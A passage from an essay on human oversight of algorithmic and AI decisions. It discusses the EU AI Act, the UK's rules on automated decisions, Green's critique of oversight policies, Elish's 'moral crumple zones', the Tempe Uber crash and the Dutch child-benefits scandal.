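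Human review does little to solve this problem. Officials are not elected, and thousands of separate judgements may be harder for a parliament to control than one published rule that a computer applies to everyone. Amnesty International's proposal for a public register of government algorithms addresses the problem more directly.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least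 two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many errors those people must catch.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but the EU has postponed them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, says most companies must comply by December 2027. McClune complains that nobody has explained how to meet the requirement or who the person in the loop should be. Appointing someone also does not guarantee human judgement. McClune cites a report that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their work grading its models' answers because they had let AI do the grading.

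The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's rules on automated decisions, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. They cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in which no person was meaningfully involved. Organisations may now make such decisions more freely than before, although restrictions remain where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In return, they must inform the person affected and let her put her case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

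The EU's rule therefore has a person oversee the system while it runs, and the British rule provides a human reviewer afterwards for people who want to object. The British approach suits the argument from contestability, and it directs reviewers' time to decisions that someone has already challenged. But it helps only people who know they have grounds to complain, and an applicant whom a model wrongly turns down may assume she did not qualify.

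The British safeguards apply only when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so an organisation that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to provide them. The Dutch officials examined each application against the legal requirements, which might well have counted as meaningful involvement. Under such a rule, the parents could have lost these safeguards because a person had reviewed their files, although they would have kept their ordinary rights of appeal.

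### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He also found that by relying on this oversight anyway, the policies let a government adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and present the human reviewer as the safeguard.

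The Dutch model fits this description. The authorities could truthfully say that trained staff, not the model, made every decision on benefits. But this did not answer the complaint about nationality, because staff could not see how the model had selected people.

Green's first claim is too strong for some settings. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County used helpful information that their software lacked, although most of the judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have. If a law requires human review in both settings without measuring its effect in either, the review will sometimes protect people and sometimes only appear to.

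His remedy allows for this variation. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. The Colorado child-welfare agency could cite its trial, but many agencies would have no comparable evidence, and the requirement could delay useful systems along with harmful ones.

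### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when something goes wrong with an automated system, its operator can similarly absorb the legal and moral blame, despite having had limited control over what happened. This limits the damage to the system and the company behind it.

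In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that her only job had been to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time with one employee alone in the car.

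The case partly supports Elish. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Only the operator faced a criminal charge, even though Uber had made the decisions about staffing, alerts and emergency braking, which the operator could not change.

However, she was partly responsible. Her job was to watch the road, and the investigators believed that she could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by doing so. Her lawyers disputed part of the account, saying that she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television show was playing on a different phone. A tedious and badly designed job does not excuse watching television in a moving car. Elish's argument works best here as a claim about how the blame was divided, which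 leaves room for the operator to deserve some of it.

Prosecution can also be a poor way to prevent future crashes. The threat of punishment may deter someone from bringing a phone, but it will not enable a person to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happens.

### Moving the duty to institutions and designers

If one operator can't bear the whole responsibility, other people have to share it. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing automated vehicles. Each application would include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and experts would assess it. This resembles Green's proposal, since the company would have to show how its human safeguard will work before anyone relies on it. At the time of the report, submitting safety assessments to the federal regulator was voluntary. Sixteen developers had done so, while 62 had permits to test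 in California alone.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the link between one person and one machine. Professionals learn from colleagues who disagree with them, and confident AI output may make them less likely to consult one another. Professionals also need contact with the people their decisions affect, and with developers, so that problems noticed in use can lead to changes in the system. Banks offers this as a theory and has not tested it.

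The cases fit it reasonably well. A second operator in the Tempe car might have noticed the pedestrian, or reminded the first to put her phone away. The Dutch officials could have learned from the parents. At OpenAI the right people did talk to one another, but the company gave more weight to its measurements than to its testers, so contact alone is not enough.

One objection to shared responsibility is that it can leave nobody responsible. Each person in a large organisation can point to someone else, and an organisation can't go to prison. In the Dutch scandal, institutions were held responsible. The tax authorities received a fine, the cabinet resigned, and the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused. These consequences were serious, but they came years after the harm, and taxpayers bore the cost. In 2021 some parents still faced waiting years for their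 money.

Holding institutions partly responsible need not clear the operator. Uber could answer for the crew size, the missing alert and the disabled brakes, and the operator for using her phone. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. An operator who ignored those alerts would have had much less of an excuse.
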